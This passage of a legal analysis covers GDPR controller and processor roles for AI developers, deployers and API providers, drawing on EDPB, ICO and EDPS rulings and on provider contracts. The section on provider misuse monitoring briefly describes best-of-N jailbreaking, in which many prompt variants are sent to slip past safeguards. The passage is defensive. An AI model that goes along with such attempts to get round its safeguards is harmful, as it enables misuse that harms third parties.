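In September 2025 the Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P) that pseudonymised data might not be personal data for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned, according to PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which handles failing banks in the EU, had collected comments from people affected by its 2017 resolution of Banco Popular Español. It passed comments to the firm Deloitte with codes in place of names, and had not mentioned this in its privacy statement.

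The EDPB uses this relative approach in its draft guidelines on anonymisation, published alongside the scraping guidelines. One dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another (Sidley, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026). The Commission also based its disputed proposal to redefine personal data on its reading of the judgment (Stalla-Bourdillon, *Cracking the Anonymisation Test*, 2026).

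The judgment, if applied to models, could help a deployer more than a developer. A developer that has kept its training data can check a generated address against the original page. A hospital that receives a copy of the weights may have no comparable way to find out whether the address is real or whom it concerns. In theory, the same weights could therefore be personal data for the developer but anonymous for the hospital.

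The analogy with Deloitte is limited, though, because Deloitte received codes and would have needed further information to identify anyone, whereas a language model may produce a name together with the telephone number. A developer could forbid its customers to extract personal data, but Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPBs Draft Guidelines* (2026) notes that a contractual ban counts for less, even if it binds the parties. The Court also limited what the original holder could gain from the argument by holding that the SRB's duty to inform people about the recipients of their data depended on whether the SRB could identify those people, regardless of whether Deloitte could.

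### When the training broke the law

The EDPB lists measures a regulator can take if it finds that a developer had no valid legal basis for training its model. They range from a fine or a temporary restriction to deletion of the unlawfully processed data. If the developer cannot separate out that data, the regulator may order it to delete the whole dataset, or even the model, provided the order is proportionate. The regulator can also consider whether retraining would remedy the breach.

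In the ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, developers mainly argued that retraining a model to erase someone's data would be impractical or technically unfeasible, and they preferred output filters. Civil-society groups replied that developing and deploying the models is unlawful if developers cannot uphold people's rights.

If a developer is ordered to delete unlawfully processed data and the model's weights contain that data, the developer cannot go on using it in a chatbot. Without such an order, the EDPB leaves regulators to assess case by case how the breach affects the developer's later use of the model. The regulator should ask whether training and deployment have separate purposes. If the developer relies on legitimate interests for the chatbot, the regulator should also consider the breach when weighing those interests against people's rights.

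If another company deploys the model and the weights still contain personal data, the developer and the deployer must each be able to show that their own processing is lawful. The developer's breach does not automatically become the deployer's, but the deployer cannot ignore it. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, a developer that erases unlawfully processed data may also have to tell the companies that received the data, which would alert a deployer to a fault it could not have found itself.

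If a developer trained a model unlawfully but made it anonymous before anyone deployed it, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to running the model, so the earlier breach should not affect its later use. The GDPR applies again when the deployer processes new personal data, such as a customer file pasted into a prompt, and that processing is judged separately. The regulator can still penalise the developer for the original training.

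This gives developers a strong reason to claim that their models are anonymous, but the EDPB says that asserting this is not enough. National law may also be stricter. The EDPB cites a provision of Italy's data protection code that bars anyone from using data processed in breach of the rules. Itxaso Dominguez de Olazabal of the digital-rights network EDRi told Euronews (2024) that the discretion left to national authorities could lead to inconsistent enforcement. A deployer operating in several countries could therefore face regulators who disagree about the same weights.

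### What a deployer has to check

A deployer using another company's model must make what the EDPB calls an "appropriate assessment" of whether the developer trained it on unlawfully processed data. It should consider where the data came from, including whether any came from a data breach. It should also check whether a regulator or court has found an infringement, because after such a finding it can hardly claim not to have known. The assessment should be more thorough if using the model poses greater risks to the people whose data went into it.

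The deployer cannot rely entirely on the supplier's assurances. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to declare, among other things, that a system complies with data-protection law. Regulators may take that declaration into account, but the EDPB does not regard it as conclusive. Alston & Bird's *EU regulators outline GDPR requirements for AI web scraping* notes that deployers can themselves face enforcement action if they fail to make the necessary checks.

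If the deployer relies on legitimate interests, the developer's breach also counts when those interests are weighed against people's rights. A minor failing during training should matter less than a serious one. The EDPB also mentions technical protections built in during development, such as filters or access limits, that the deployer "cannot circumvent or influence". These can help the deployer's case because they may stop anyone, including its own staff, from reaching the unlawfully processed data.

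The deployer's lack of control thus counts partly in its favour. That makes sense for preventing leaks, since a careless deployer cannot switch off a filter it cannot access. But the lack of control is less helpful if the filter fails. A deployer that sees a memorised address get through may be able to add its own filter, but it cannot fix the original one. It must either ask the developer to act or stop using the model.

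One detailed example of a deployer attempting this assessment is from Denmark, where two state agencies, Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It, prepared a data-protection impact assessment for public authorities that wanted to use Microsoft 365 Copilot. Kammeradvokaten contributed the opinion, dated 3 October 2025, on the underlying models. The authorities planned to use Copilot for general internal work such as summarising reports, for a staff support chat, and for casework that included drafting letters and decisions for citizens.

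Kammeradvokaten could not readily find a list of the models used in Copilot. Microsoft Denmark replied that the product depended mostly on OpenAI's newer models, for which system cards were available. A system card is a developer's published account of a model and how it was tested. In its card for GPT-4.5, which Microsoft offered through its cloud, OpenAI described the training data as a mix of publicly available data, data from partners and datasets made in-house, and said it filtered the data to reduce personal information. This description is too general for a customer to judge whether OpenAI obtained any particular source lawfully.

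Kammeradvokaten concluded that the courts would most likely hold that Copilot's models contain personal data. The authorities would therefore be processing that data when they used the product, and would have to check how it had been obtained. Kammeradvokaten found that the planned uses would not be unlawful, but acknowledged some litigation risk because no court or regulator had yet made clear how thorough the check must be. It advised the authorities to follow the pending investigations of OpenAI and to plan how they could stop using Copilot within a reasonable time.

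The conclusion is cautious but has wide implications. The EDPB's scenario concerns a company that "acquired" a model, whereas Copilot's users send requests to models that remain on Microsoft's servers. If using a hosted model means processing the personal data in its weights, almost every business customer has to investigate training that it did not commission and cannot inspect. The exit strategy is a realistic response, because a Danish authority can stop using the model but cannot correct its weights.

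### Weights that anyone can download

The ICO considers publishing weights, code or training data to be processing if they contain personal data, because publication discloses that data to others. The developer must then ensure that the release is fair, lawful and transparent to the people concerned. On Hamburg's view, a language model contains no personal data, so publishing the weights alone would not trigger these duties.

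Anonymity is also hardest to establish for published weights. The EDPB points out that an unknown number of people can try an unknown range of methods on a publicly available model. They can run it without the developer's filters, make as many attempts as their computers allow, and keep their copies while extraction techniques improve. A developer might be able to show that extraction is unlikely today but have little idea what someone could extract from the same copy in five years.

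The ICO expects developers to erase or effectively anonymise personal data before publishing a model. If they cannot, they should use "structured access", which means providing the model through an API or on local hardware with suitable technical and organisational limits. Developers should also consider the loss of control over a published model when they justify training it. If a developer relies on legitimate interests, its balancing test should include, from the start, the risk that others will misuse a freely available model, even though the misuse would happen later and elsewhere.

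A company that downloads a model's weights is likely to be a separate controller, so if the weights contain personal data, the company too must make the assessment described by the EDPB of how the developer obtained that data. The company will find it harder to rely on protections it "cannot circumvent", because it may be able to remove them. Individuals who use a model for purely personal purposes do not have these duties.

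The original developer can train and publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it and may not know whom to tell. Article 19 of the GDPR excuses a controller from notifying recipients if this is impossible or would involve disproportionate effort, and a developer could plausibly invoke that exception for anonymous downloads. A regulator can order the developer to delete its own copy, but it would have to pursue other controllers separately and may be unable to find them.

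Someone who downloads open weights can try to repair the model without waiting for the developer. Independent researchers can also test the weights directly, as Cooper and colleagues did with Llama. But the downloader usually lacks the original training data and may lack the expertise to find the cause of a fault or confirm that it is fixed.

If the housing association's vendor had downloaded its model instead of using an API, it would have its own copy of the weights that produced the false conviction. The vendor could try to fix the fault immediately, without the developer's permission. But a later fix by the developer would reach the association's staff only if the vendor learned of the new version and installed it.

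## Using a hosted model through an API

A vendor that uses a model through an API sends the tenant's data to the company that runs the model. Standard contracts call that company a processor, but the ICO has questioned this label since August 2024.

### The route of one prompt

The housing officer types a short request for a summary of the tenant's history. The vendor's product finds the tenant's file and selects extracts, such as the rent account, repair requests and notes from earlier visits. It combines these with its standing instructions and the officer's request, and sends the whole text, called a prompt, to the API. The API provider's servers run the prompt through the model, which generates the summary, including the false conviction. Other software on those servers may check the prompt and the summary for misuse. The provider returns the summary to the vendor, whose product displays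 it to the officer. Either company may keep a copy.

The usual contracts label the association as controller, the vendor as its processor and the API provider as a sub-processor at every step. The data-processing addendum that OpenAI has used since January 2026 covers both customers that are controllers and customers that are themselves processors, like the vendor here (OpenAI, 2025). For transfers of UK data, it applies a different set of standard clauses to each.

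The association usually has no contract with the API provider. According to Anthropic's *How do I view and sign your Data Processing Addendum (DPA)?*, anyone who uses Claude through another company's platform is subject to that company's terms. Vendors therefore have to cover the model in their own contracts. For example, the German software company BRYTER supplements its data-processing contract with *Addendum Claude* (2026) for customers that use Claude in its product BEAMON AI.

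A vendor may also have two roles in the same exchange. GC AI describes itself as a processor for its customers' personal data but a controller for personal data in user accounts and usage records. If the association's vendor used similar terms, it would be a processor for the tenant's file and a controller for the record of when the officer logged in.

The data takes a different route if a cloud company hosts a model that someone else developed. Microsoft states that it runs the models on its AI platform entirely on its own servers, with no live connection to their developers, and does not share customers' logs with them. The original developer never receives the tenant's file, so it is not a sub-processor. This protects her privacy, but the cloud company that processes her data may be unable to retrain the model.

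### Contract terms at three providers

A processor must follow documented instructions, so it matters who writes them. OpenAI's addendum defines the customer's instructions as the contract, the order form, and any settings the customer chooses in the service. OpenAI therefore drafts most of the instructions it must follow, and the customer adopts them by signing up. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) also treats the agreement as a source of the customer's instructions. Microsoft's standard data-protection addendum for cloud services covers its hosted OpenAI models, according to Srilakshmi C (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum.

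Rules on retention and monitoring are mostly in separate documents, including OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), Anthropic's *Covered Models* and Microsoft's abuse-monitoring page. "Zero data retention" means the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft (Azure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The contract and the customer's settings | The contract and other documented instructions | Standard cloud data-protection addendum |
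| Retention | None after the request for eligible customers with zero data retention; return or deletion on instruction when the contract ends | By default, at least 30 days for the most capable models; deletion within 30 days of the contract ending, unless Anthropic needs the data to combat harmful use or for legal reasons | May store prompts and answers for abuse review, unless it approves modified monitoring |
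| Training | Only if the customer opts in | Only with explicit permission | No training of shared models on customer data |
| Misuse monitoring | Automated; a newer system reports only the type and severity of an alert | Automated, with human review of flagged content | Automated and human; eligible customers may apply for changes |

The promises not to train on customers' prompts strengthen all three companies' claim to be processors, because such training would serve the provider's own purpose. Their claim is weaker for retention and monitoring, and their terms differ more on these points.

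Some standard wording fits the housing association poorly. Anthropic's addendum lists the special categories of personal data, such as health information, as "None". OpenAI's addendum states that nobody intends to transfer sensitive data unless a user unexpectedly includes it. But a vendor that sells to housing associations should expect health information in tenancy files, such as the reason a tenant needs a stairlift. Article 28 of the GDPR requires the contract to state the type of personal data involved, which a form drafted for every customer may get wrong.

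The contracts also direct complaints away from the company that runs the model. If the tenant writes to OpenAI about data it handles for a customer, OpenAI will notify that customer or redirect her to it, and will not answer her without the customer's written authorisation. Anthropic forwards such requests to the customer and may tell the person to contact the customer. In this chain the customer is the vendor, which would have to pass her request to the association. Both model companies promise to help their customers respond, but neither clause expressly requires them to change a model.

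Audits have a similar limitation. OpenAI's customers may audit the company once a year at their own expense, but only if the audit is necessary to confirm that OpenAI is handling customer data as agreed. Where the law permits, OpenAI may offer a summary of existing audit reports. An audit could show that OpenAI had deleted the tenant's file on time, but it is not meant to explain why the model invented a conviction.

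### Knowing every company in the chain

In October 2024, at the Danish authority's request, the EDPB adopted *Opinion 22/2024*, which describes what controllers must know about their suppliers. The opinion covers all processing chains, not just those involving AI. A controller should always have on hand the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor, and a description of what each one does. This applies however long the chain is and however low the risk. Processors should supply the information and keep it up to date.

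The controller must also check that each company offers sufficient guarantees that it will protect the data. How thoroughly it checks depends on the risk to the people concerned. It may start with information from its direct processor, but should ask for more if that information is incomplete or raises questions. It need not routinely collect every contract further down the chain, although it may sometimes need a copy to demonstrate compliance. It remains responsible when a sub-processor sends data outside the European Economic Area. The opinion does not bind the UK, but the UK's version of Article 28 is nearly identical.

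For the housing association, the list would include the vendor, the API provider and any company the API provider uses to store or process prompts. The association depends on the vendor to keep the list current, because notices of changes go to the vendor. OpenAI announces new sub-processors through its blog, within the service or by email to customers who subscribe, and allows 30 days for objections. Anthropic allows 15 days and treats silence as consent. Much of the objection period may have passed by the time a notice reaches the association.

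An objection doesn't necessarily stop the change. OpenAI promises to look for a commercially reasonable alternative. If the two sides cannot agree, either may end the contract, so in practice objecting may give the customer only the right to leave.

A complete list would show the association where the tenant's file had gone, but not how the model works. If a cloud company hosts the model without giving the developer any data, the developer would not be on the list. The association could then comply fully with the opinion and still have no contact at the company that trained the model.

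### The ICO's argument for joint control

In its call for evidence, the ICO looks at who makes the "overarching" decisions about the nature, scope, context and purpose of the processing. It gives the example of a law firm that uses a language model to summarise legal documents. The firm decides the purpose and the context, which is internal work on documents that may name clients and other people. It has much less say over the nature and scope, because the developer chose the training data, the basic design of the network, the training settings, the safety measures and how to distribute the model.

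These choices partly determine how the model will handle the firm's documents. If the firm understood and could influence them, it might still control the processing as a whole. The ICO gives two options to a buyer of a hosted, or "closed-access", model if the buyer cannot do both. The buyer can ask the developer for enough information to make informed decisions, or it can accept that it does not control part of the processing and identify who does. That party, usually the developer, may be a controller or joint controller for that part.

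The ICO expects developers and deployers of closed models to share objectives and influence in many cases, which would make them joint controllers. But a developer may be a processor if the customer can influence both the purposes and the means, which may be possible when the developer supplies enough information for the customer to verify compliance. A developer that merely made a product others use may be neither a controller nor a processor.

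The seventh row of the ICO's first table of scenarios covers hosting. Company A has developed a base model called Core and used customer data from company B to fine-tune it into Core-2. A then runs Core-2 on its own cloud to generate answers for B. The ICO gives two possible outcomes:

- B is the controller and A its processor, if A acts on B's instructions and B has "meaningful influence and control over the overarching decisions" while the model is in use.
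- A and B are joint controllers, if they jointly determine the purpose and means. Their influence may be unequal, but their purposes and means are "inextricably linked in terms of the outcome".

The ICO does not specify how much influence is meaningful. B at least supplied data to adapt the model, whereas the housing association uses a standard model through a vendor and has probably never spoken to the developer. On the ICO's reasoning, the association's case seems closer to the second outcome.

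The difficulty is again identifying the developer's purpose. The ICO relies on "shared objectives" to establish one, but it does not explain what objective the developer has in a law firm's summary, or the tenant's, beyond earning a fee. The argument is more convincing for operations where the developer has a further interest.

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Service* (2021), published before businesses widely used hosted language models, Jennifer Cobbe and Jatinder Singh argued that companies selling AI as a service were often joint controllers with their customers for parts of the processing. They also pointed out that the provider supplies much of an application's functionality and has far more power than most of its customers, so it is hard to describe the customer as giving the orders. Their conclusion depended partly on providers' practices at the time, such as using customers' data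 to improve their own services. If a provider has stopped doing this, the case for joint control depends more on the provider's influence over the model's design.

In its *Response to the consultation series on generative AI*, published in December 2024, the ICO kept its position. The five consultations had drawn replies from 192 organisations and 22 members of the public, but only 16 replies concerned controllership. The ICO reports that five of the seven survey respondents (71%) agreed with its analysis. That figure excludes the other nine, who replied by email. Technology companies were the largest group of respondents, with five replies.

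The December text is slightly more cautious. It describes a risk that customers of closed models lack meaningful control, and calls joint control "more likely" where both parties keep shared objectives or influence. The ICO was firmer about companies that use customer data to improve their own models. It said that a company that processes data for its own purposes is a controller for that processing, and rejected some respondents' argument that the company could remain a processor because its customers also benefit.

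### Objections from industry and their customers

Developers told the ICO that they accept being controllers for training but not for what customers do with the finished model. BSA (2024), the software industry's trade association, and the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), an industry-funded think tank, both sent submissions. CIPL's *Allocating Controllership across the Generative AI Supply Chain* (2024) treats the deployer as the key party because it chooses the use, judges whether the model is suitable and decides whether to put personal data into it, often without the developer's knowledge. CIPL accepts that developers are likely to be controllers for training, but thinks joint control should not be the starting assumption after that stage.

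The EDPB's guidelines give industry some support because they let a processor choose the technical means, and on this view a model is just another tool. This argument is convincing for the choice of servers or programming language, but less so for a model's tendency to add facts about people, because that affects what personal data the customer ends up with.

CIPL also argues that the ICO confuses information with control. A deployer's failure to understand a model may mean that the developer needs to be more transparent, but it does not make the developer a controller. Even a less sophisticated deployer can test how the model performs in its own work, and neglecting its duties does not transfer them to the developer. The CJEU's fan-page judgment supports CIPL on the deployer's responsibility, but does not settle whether a supplier with no purpose of its own would share that responsibility.

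In CIPL's main example, Developer A licenses a trained model to Deployer B, which fine-tunes it or builds it into products, and A has "no further control" over B's decisions. This describes a downloaded copy well, but not the harder case of a hosted model, where the hosting company still runs every request and can usually change the filters or withdraw the model. CIPL's conclusion may be right for hosted models too, but that claim needs a separate argument.

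Liability is another concern. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, a controller involved in unlawful processing can be liable to the injured person for the entire damage and must then recover the other parties' shares from them. A developer with thousands of business customers cannot check what each one does. If it had to share liability for all of them, it might raise its prices or refuse to serve hospitals and housing associations, whose data is the most sensitive. Article 82 exempts a party that proves it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage, but a developer whose model invented the conviction would find that hard to prove.

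Customers may also prefer sole control. A bank or law firm with strict confidentiality duties may not want its supplier to have any say over client data. A supplier acting as a joint controller would also need its own legal basis for processing that data.

Cripps' *Do you agree with the analysis presented in the call for evidence?*, the law firm's reply to the ICO, accepts that companies in the generative AI chain often mislabel their relationships. But it mainly warns that dividing responsibilities among the developer, the deployer and many other companies could be unworkable. A trade body warned the ICO that the stronger party might push its obligations onto the weaker one, and that joint control could delay responses to people who ask for their data. One technology company preferred clear contracts that define roles and liabilities.

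The ICO answered that joint controllers can divide their duties unequally. The concern about bargaining power also applies to the existing system, because a dominant developer can push duties onto its customers under either label. Kathryn Wynn of Pinsent Masons observed that developers may sell access on non-negotiable terms that assume the customer is the controller, and that a single approach is unlikely to be accurate for everyone. Joint control would at least let the tenant exercise her rights against either party.

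### How France and South Korea approach suppliers

The French authority, the CNIL, has no general presumption for or against joint control. Its *AI system development* (2026) bases the developer's role on how much the customer decided. A company that develops a system for a customer is a processor if the customer sets the purpose, the means and the techniques. It is the controller if the customer provides only a goal and the company designs the system. The second case would apply if a housing association asked for "something to prepare our staff for visits" and left the rest to its vendor.

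The recommendations cover development, not deployment, so they do not settle who is responsible when a finished model responds to a prompt. A separate CNIL how-to sheet lists hardware, software and security among the essential means, whereas the EDPB lets processors choose software and detailed security measures. If regulators applied the CNIL's wording literally, almost every cloud company would be a controller, which the CNIL presumably did not intend. Guidance that the CNIL adopted in June 2025 for all organisations gives more weight to actual decisions than to contract labels, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Commission on Informatics and Liberty adopted guidance*.

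In its August 2025 guidelines on generative AI, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission distinguishes organisations that use a hosted commercial model from those that adapt a published model or develop their own. It advises organisations using a hosted model to check the provider's licence and data-processing terms, and it favours business versions of these services because they offer stronger protections. These steps help customers control what happens to their data, but give them less control over the model's design, which a business licence normally leaves to the provider.

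### A provider that scans for misuse

Providers check how people use their models, partly because some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. Each request in an espionage or data-extortion campaign can also look harmless on its own. To find such patterns, a monitoring system needs to examine stored prompts and answers together.

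From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, including for business customers that had zero data retention on earlier models. The rule also covered customers who used the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Automated systems scan the stored text. Anthropic's staff cannot read it by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can see flagged content, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

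Anthropic decided which data to keep, for how long and who could see it, which are essential means under the EDPB's guidelines. Customers could accept the rule or use an older model. The purpose was also largely Anthropic's own, to stop people from using its models to cause harm. For this operation, Anthropic looks more like a controller than a processor, even if it remains a processor when it generates the answers.

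A provider could argue that monitoring is part of a secure service. Article 32 of the GDPR requires both processors and controllers to protect data, and some of the misuse Anthropic found involved stolen customer credentials, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026). A customer would surely want to know if an intruder was using its account. An earlier OpenAI contract took this approach. In the version reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Processing Requirements Clause in Contracts*, OpenAI processed data "on Customer's behalf" for purposes that included monitoring abuse, trust and safety.

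That argument holds for monitoring that detects intruders, but not for monitoring that detects customers who break the provider's rules. A company that checks whether its customer is committing fraud, and may cut off their access, is hardly acting on the customer's behalf. The ICO's view on model improvement also applies here, because the purpose is still the provider's even if customers benefit. It therefore seems best to treat the provider as a processor when it protects a customer's account and as a controller when it enforces its own usage policy.

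A provider that is a controller for monitoring needs its own legal basis. It would also normally have to inform the people whose data it stores, who may include the tenant. Data about health or criminal convictions requires further justification. The association would need a lawful reason to share the tenant's file for monitoring, and might have to mention this sharing in its privacy notice. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* does not apply to data that Anthropic processes on behalf of its commercial customers. If Anthropic is a controller for some of that data, the tenant may find no notice that covers it.

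OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, even for customers with zero data retention, because the law obliges it to report such material. The GDPR lets a processor depart from the controller's instructions when EU or member-state law requires it. OpenAI's addendum is broader and covers any law that applies to the company. The EDPB found in *Opinion 22/2024* that such wording does not in itself break the rules on processors, but also does not release a processor from its GDPR duties.

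Many customers objected to Anthropic's retention rule. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of them. In August, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests without giving OpenAI's staff access to the content. The customer's data stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert and can use them to decide whether to act against the account.

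Anthropic followed in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the system entered public beta in November. Until it reaches them, eligible organisations can use Anthropic's top generally available models with zero data retention for their own internal applications. The housing association depends on its vendor for this option, because only certain products built on Claude may offer it to their business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic.

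Moving the data does not necessarily change the provider's role. In the Jehovah's Witnesses case, the Court held that a party could be a controller without seeing the personal data. Wherever the text is stored, a provider still influences the processing for its own purposes if it defines misuse, requires the scan and acts on the result. But the new systems transfer some essential decisions to the customer. Willing reports that Anthropic's customers can decide who reviews flagged activity and use their own access policies and encryption keys. This makes it easier to describe the customer as controlling storage and review, although the provider may still be responsible for the scanning rules and alerts.

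Privacy protections may reduce safety. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate if it modifies monitoring and no human reviews the content. The newer systems are meant to lessen this effect, but they give the provider's staff less information when an alert is ambiguous. OpenAI lets the customer choose whether to share the underlying text, and a customer that is itself misusing the model has little reason to share it.

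The tenant would gain little if the provider were classed as a controller for monitoring. Under *Fashion ID*, that role would not make the provider responsible for the summary. She could ask for access to the stored copy or for its deletion, but the provider would probably delete it within a month anyway. The scanning software is designed to detect fraud and cyberattacks, so it would be unlikely to flag a routine summary containing a false conviction.

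## Suppliers whose claim to be a processor was tested

The argument about hosted models has mostly taken place in guidance and consultation replies. But Microsoft and Google also run office and school software in the cloud, under contracts that label the customer as controller and the supplier as processor, and in several cases authorities have compared those labels with what the supplier actually did. Courts in California have considered a related question about AI software that processes telephone calls.

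### The Commission's instructions to Microsoft

The most detailed examination of a cloud supplier's role is a decision that the EDPS (2024) issued on 8 March 2024, after almost three years of investigating the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365. The Commission uses the software, which includes Word, Outlook and Teams, under a licensing agreement it signed with Microsoft Ireland in May 2021. EU institutions have their own data-protection law, Regulation 2018/1725, which closely follows the GDPR. The EDPS supervises them in place of a national authority.

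The agreement made Microsoft the Commission's processor. It defined the Commission's instructions as the contract, the product documentation and the settings the Commission chose, much as OpenAI's addendum does for API customers. It allowed Microsoft to process personal data to provide the services, including troubleshooting and "ongoing improvement", and for Microsoft's own "business operations".

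The EDPS found that the Commission had not properly specified which types of data Microsoft could process. The contract defined "service generated data", for example, as whatever data Microsoft generated by running an online service. Microsoft did not publish an inventory of this data, for commercial secrecy and security reasons. This mattered because the data included logs that can track a user's activity in extreme detail.

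The purposes were also unclear. The contract allowed improvements to "user productivity" and "efficacy", and Microsoft said only, in a letter, that these words referred to "the general notion that these expressions depict". The Commission believed that troubleshooting covered only the services it subscribed to, but Microsoft wrote in the letter that it also covered other online services.

One finding directly concerned the AI that Microsoft used to suggest text as Commission staff typed. The contract did not mention this use, and the EDPS held that if processing involves AI or data analytics, the stated purposes must include that.

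Microsoft argued that a customer could not reasonably be expected to instruct a cloud provider in detail on how to run its core business. It said that a general understanding of the processing was enough, and that technical expertise did not turn a processor into a controller. The EDPS accepted that Microsoft could make the technical choices open to any processor and could draft instructions for the Commission to approve. But the controller had to determine every purpose and the types of personal data, even if vague contracts were common in the market. The Commission had left gaps and allowed Microsoft to fill them, so Microsoft counted as a controller for that processing.

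The same reasoning could apply to an API provider whose contract lets it use prompts for "service improvement" without defining the term. The reasoning is less useful when the problem is a faulty model. The housing association could specify that its suppliers may use tenancy files only to prepare summaries for home visits, and list every type of data in those files. That would meet much of what the EDPS required of the Commission, but a summary could still include a criminal conviction that never happened.

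### Statistics for Microsoft's own business

After an amendment in December 2023, Microsoft's business operations covered billing and account management, pay for its staff and partners, internal reporting and business modelling, and financial reporting. Under the contract, it did all of this on the Commission's behalf. To calculate usage-based pay, for example, Microsoft might count the users who had sent at least one email in a month.

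Microsoft argued that it used only anonymous statistics for these purposes. The EDPS disagreed, because Microsoft kept the underlying logs and the tables that linked its codes to individual users. Neither Microsoft nor the Commission had shown that combining the data made it impossible to identify anyone.

Microsoft also argued that its own interest in the processing was irrelevant to its role. The EDPS replied that pursuing an interest through processing is a sign of determining the purpose of that processing, and cited *Fashion ID*, in which the shop and Facebook had both benefited. It was up to Microsoft to decide how to pay its staff or prepare its forecasts, and the Commission could not be responsible for those decisions. Microsoft had also accepted a controller's responsibilities for essentially the same operations with other customers. The EDPS concluded that Microsoft was a controller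 for all four purposes, but did not decide whether it shared that role with the Commission.

An API provider that analyses its customers' usage to forecast demand or pay its sales staff is in much the same position. But this reasoning applies to the provider's records of who used the model and when. It doesn't extend easily to the tenant's summary, because the provider has no comparable business use for it.

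In the decision, the EDPS also considers that a processor acts as a controller when it departs from its instructions because the law requires it to. A model company that stores or reviews a customer's content to meet its own legal duty would therefore be a controller for that operation, even if its contract calls it a processor throughout.

### An order addressed to the customer

The EDPS left Microsoft's own compliance with the GDPR to national authorities, so all the measures listed in its press release, *European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 infringes data protection law* (2024), were addressed to the Commission. The EDPS reprimanded the Commission and gave it until 9 December 2024 to restrict Microsoft to documented instructions through contractual, technical and organisational measures. By the same date, the Commission had to stop sending data from its use of Microsoft 365 to Microsoft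 and its sub-processors in countries that the EU had not recognised as protecting data adequately.

The Commission and Microsoft each challenged the decision in the EU's General Court. According to heise online's *Microsoft 365* (2024), the Commission denied that its instructions had been unclear, and both called the remedies disproportionate. They withdrew their cases on 28 July 2025, as the EDPS's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records, so no court ruled on the finding that Microsoft was a controller.

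By then the EDPS had closed its enforcement proceedings. Its head, Wiewiórowski (2025), found in *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission's use of Microsoft 365* that the Commission was "now in control of what happens" when it used the software. An amended contract specified the data and purposes more clearly and bound Microsoft, its affiliates and its sub-processors. The Commission had also taken measures to keep the purposes and types of data specified if Microsoft later changed how the services worked.

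The order bound only the Commission, but Microsoft's service changed too. Wiewiórowski noted technical and organisational changes to how Microsoft provided the services to the Commission, and commitments to locate more of the staff and data centres involved within the EU. Other EU institutions can use the revised contract. The Commission is the lead buyer of Microsoft products for all of them, so it has bargaining power that few customers of an API provider have.

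The remedy also strengthened Microsoft's claim to be a processor, because clearer instructions left it less to decide for itself. Clearer instructions would benefit a model company in the same way. The housing association would have more control over its tenants' data, but it would remain the party responsible for the false summary.

### A school that could not answer

In June 2024 the privacy group noyb filed two complaints with Austria's data protection authority about Microsoft 365 Education, Microsoft's software for schools. One began when a pupil asked for access to personal data. Microsoft referred the request to the school, which could provide only minimal information because it had no access to data held by Microsoft (Techzine's *Microsoft 365 Education violates GDPR*). According to noyb, that complaint named the school, the local education board, the education ministry and Microsoft's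 American parent company.

The authority ruled on 8 October 2025 that the school and the ministry were joint controllers and had failed to give the pupil complete and timely information, including about cookies and transfers to third parties. Digital Policy Alert's *Austrian Data Protection Authority issued its ruling following investigation into Microsoft* reports that the authority ordered both to give full access to the pupil's data. The school and the ministry were responsible for answering even though Microsoft held much of the information.

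The authority also found that an independent controller was involved and held the American parent responsible, not its Irish subsidiary (LexisNexis, 2025). According to SpaceDaily, the authority ordered Microsoft to give the pupil access as well. Microsoft therefore could not meet its obligations just by referring the pupil to the school.

A second decision, dated 21 January 2026, concerned cookies that noyb said Microsoft had installed on pupils' devices without consent. The school and the ministry told the authority they had not known about the tracking. The authority rejected Microsoft's argument, made again in this case, that its Irish subsidiary was responsible for the software in Europe, according to CADE's *Austrian watchdog orders Microsoft to stop tracking schoolchildren in Microsoft 365 Education*. It found that Microsoft had no legal basis for the processing and gave it four weeks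 to stop using cookies that were not technically necessary. Microsoft said it was reviewing the decision (LexisNexis).

API contracts would handle the tenant's request as the pupil's was handled, with the model company referring her to its customer. The Austrian decisions suggest that a referral is not enough for data the model company processes as a controller, such as prompts it stores to enforce its own usage policy. The housing association could not excuse an incomplete answer by saying that its suppliers held the missing information.

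The second decision required the supplier itself to change how its software behaved. Removing unnecessary cookies is fairly simple, since the software can work without them. A developer cannot remove a model's tendency to invent facts about people in the same way, because the weights that produce those inventions also produce its correct answers.

### Pupils' data in Denmark and Iceland

Denmark's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, examined how municipal schools used Google Workspace, a set of online office tools. The municipalities confirmed that Google had collected pupils' personal data and used it for its own purposes, according to TechSpot's *Denmark authorities want schools to stop sending student data to Google*. On 30 January 2024, Datatilsynet ordered 53 municipalities to stop transferring data without a legal basis.

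The decision allowed schools to share data so that Google could provide the service, keep it secure, enable communication and meet legal obligations. It did not allow them to share data to help Google measure performance, develop new features, or maintain and improve Workspace, ChromeOS and the Chrome browser (Bitdefender).

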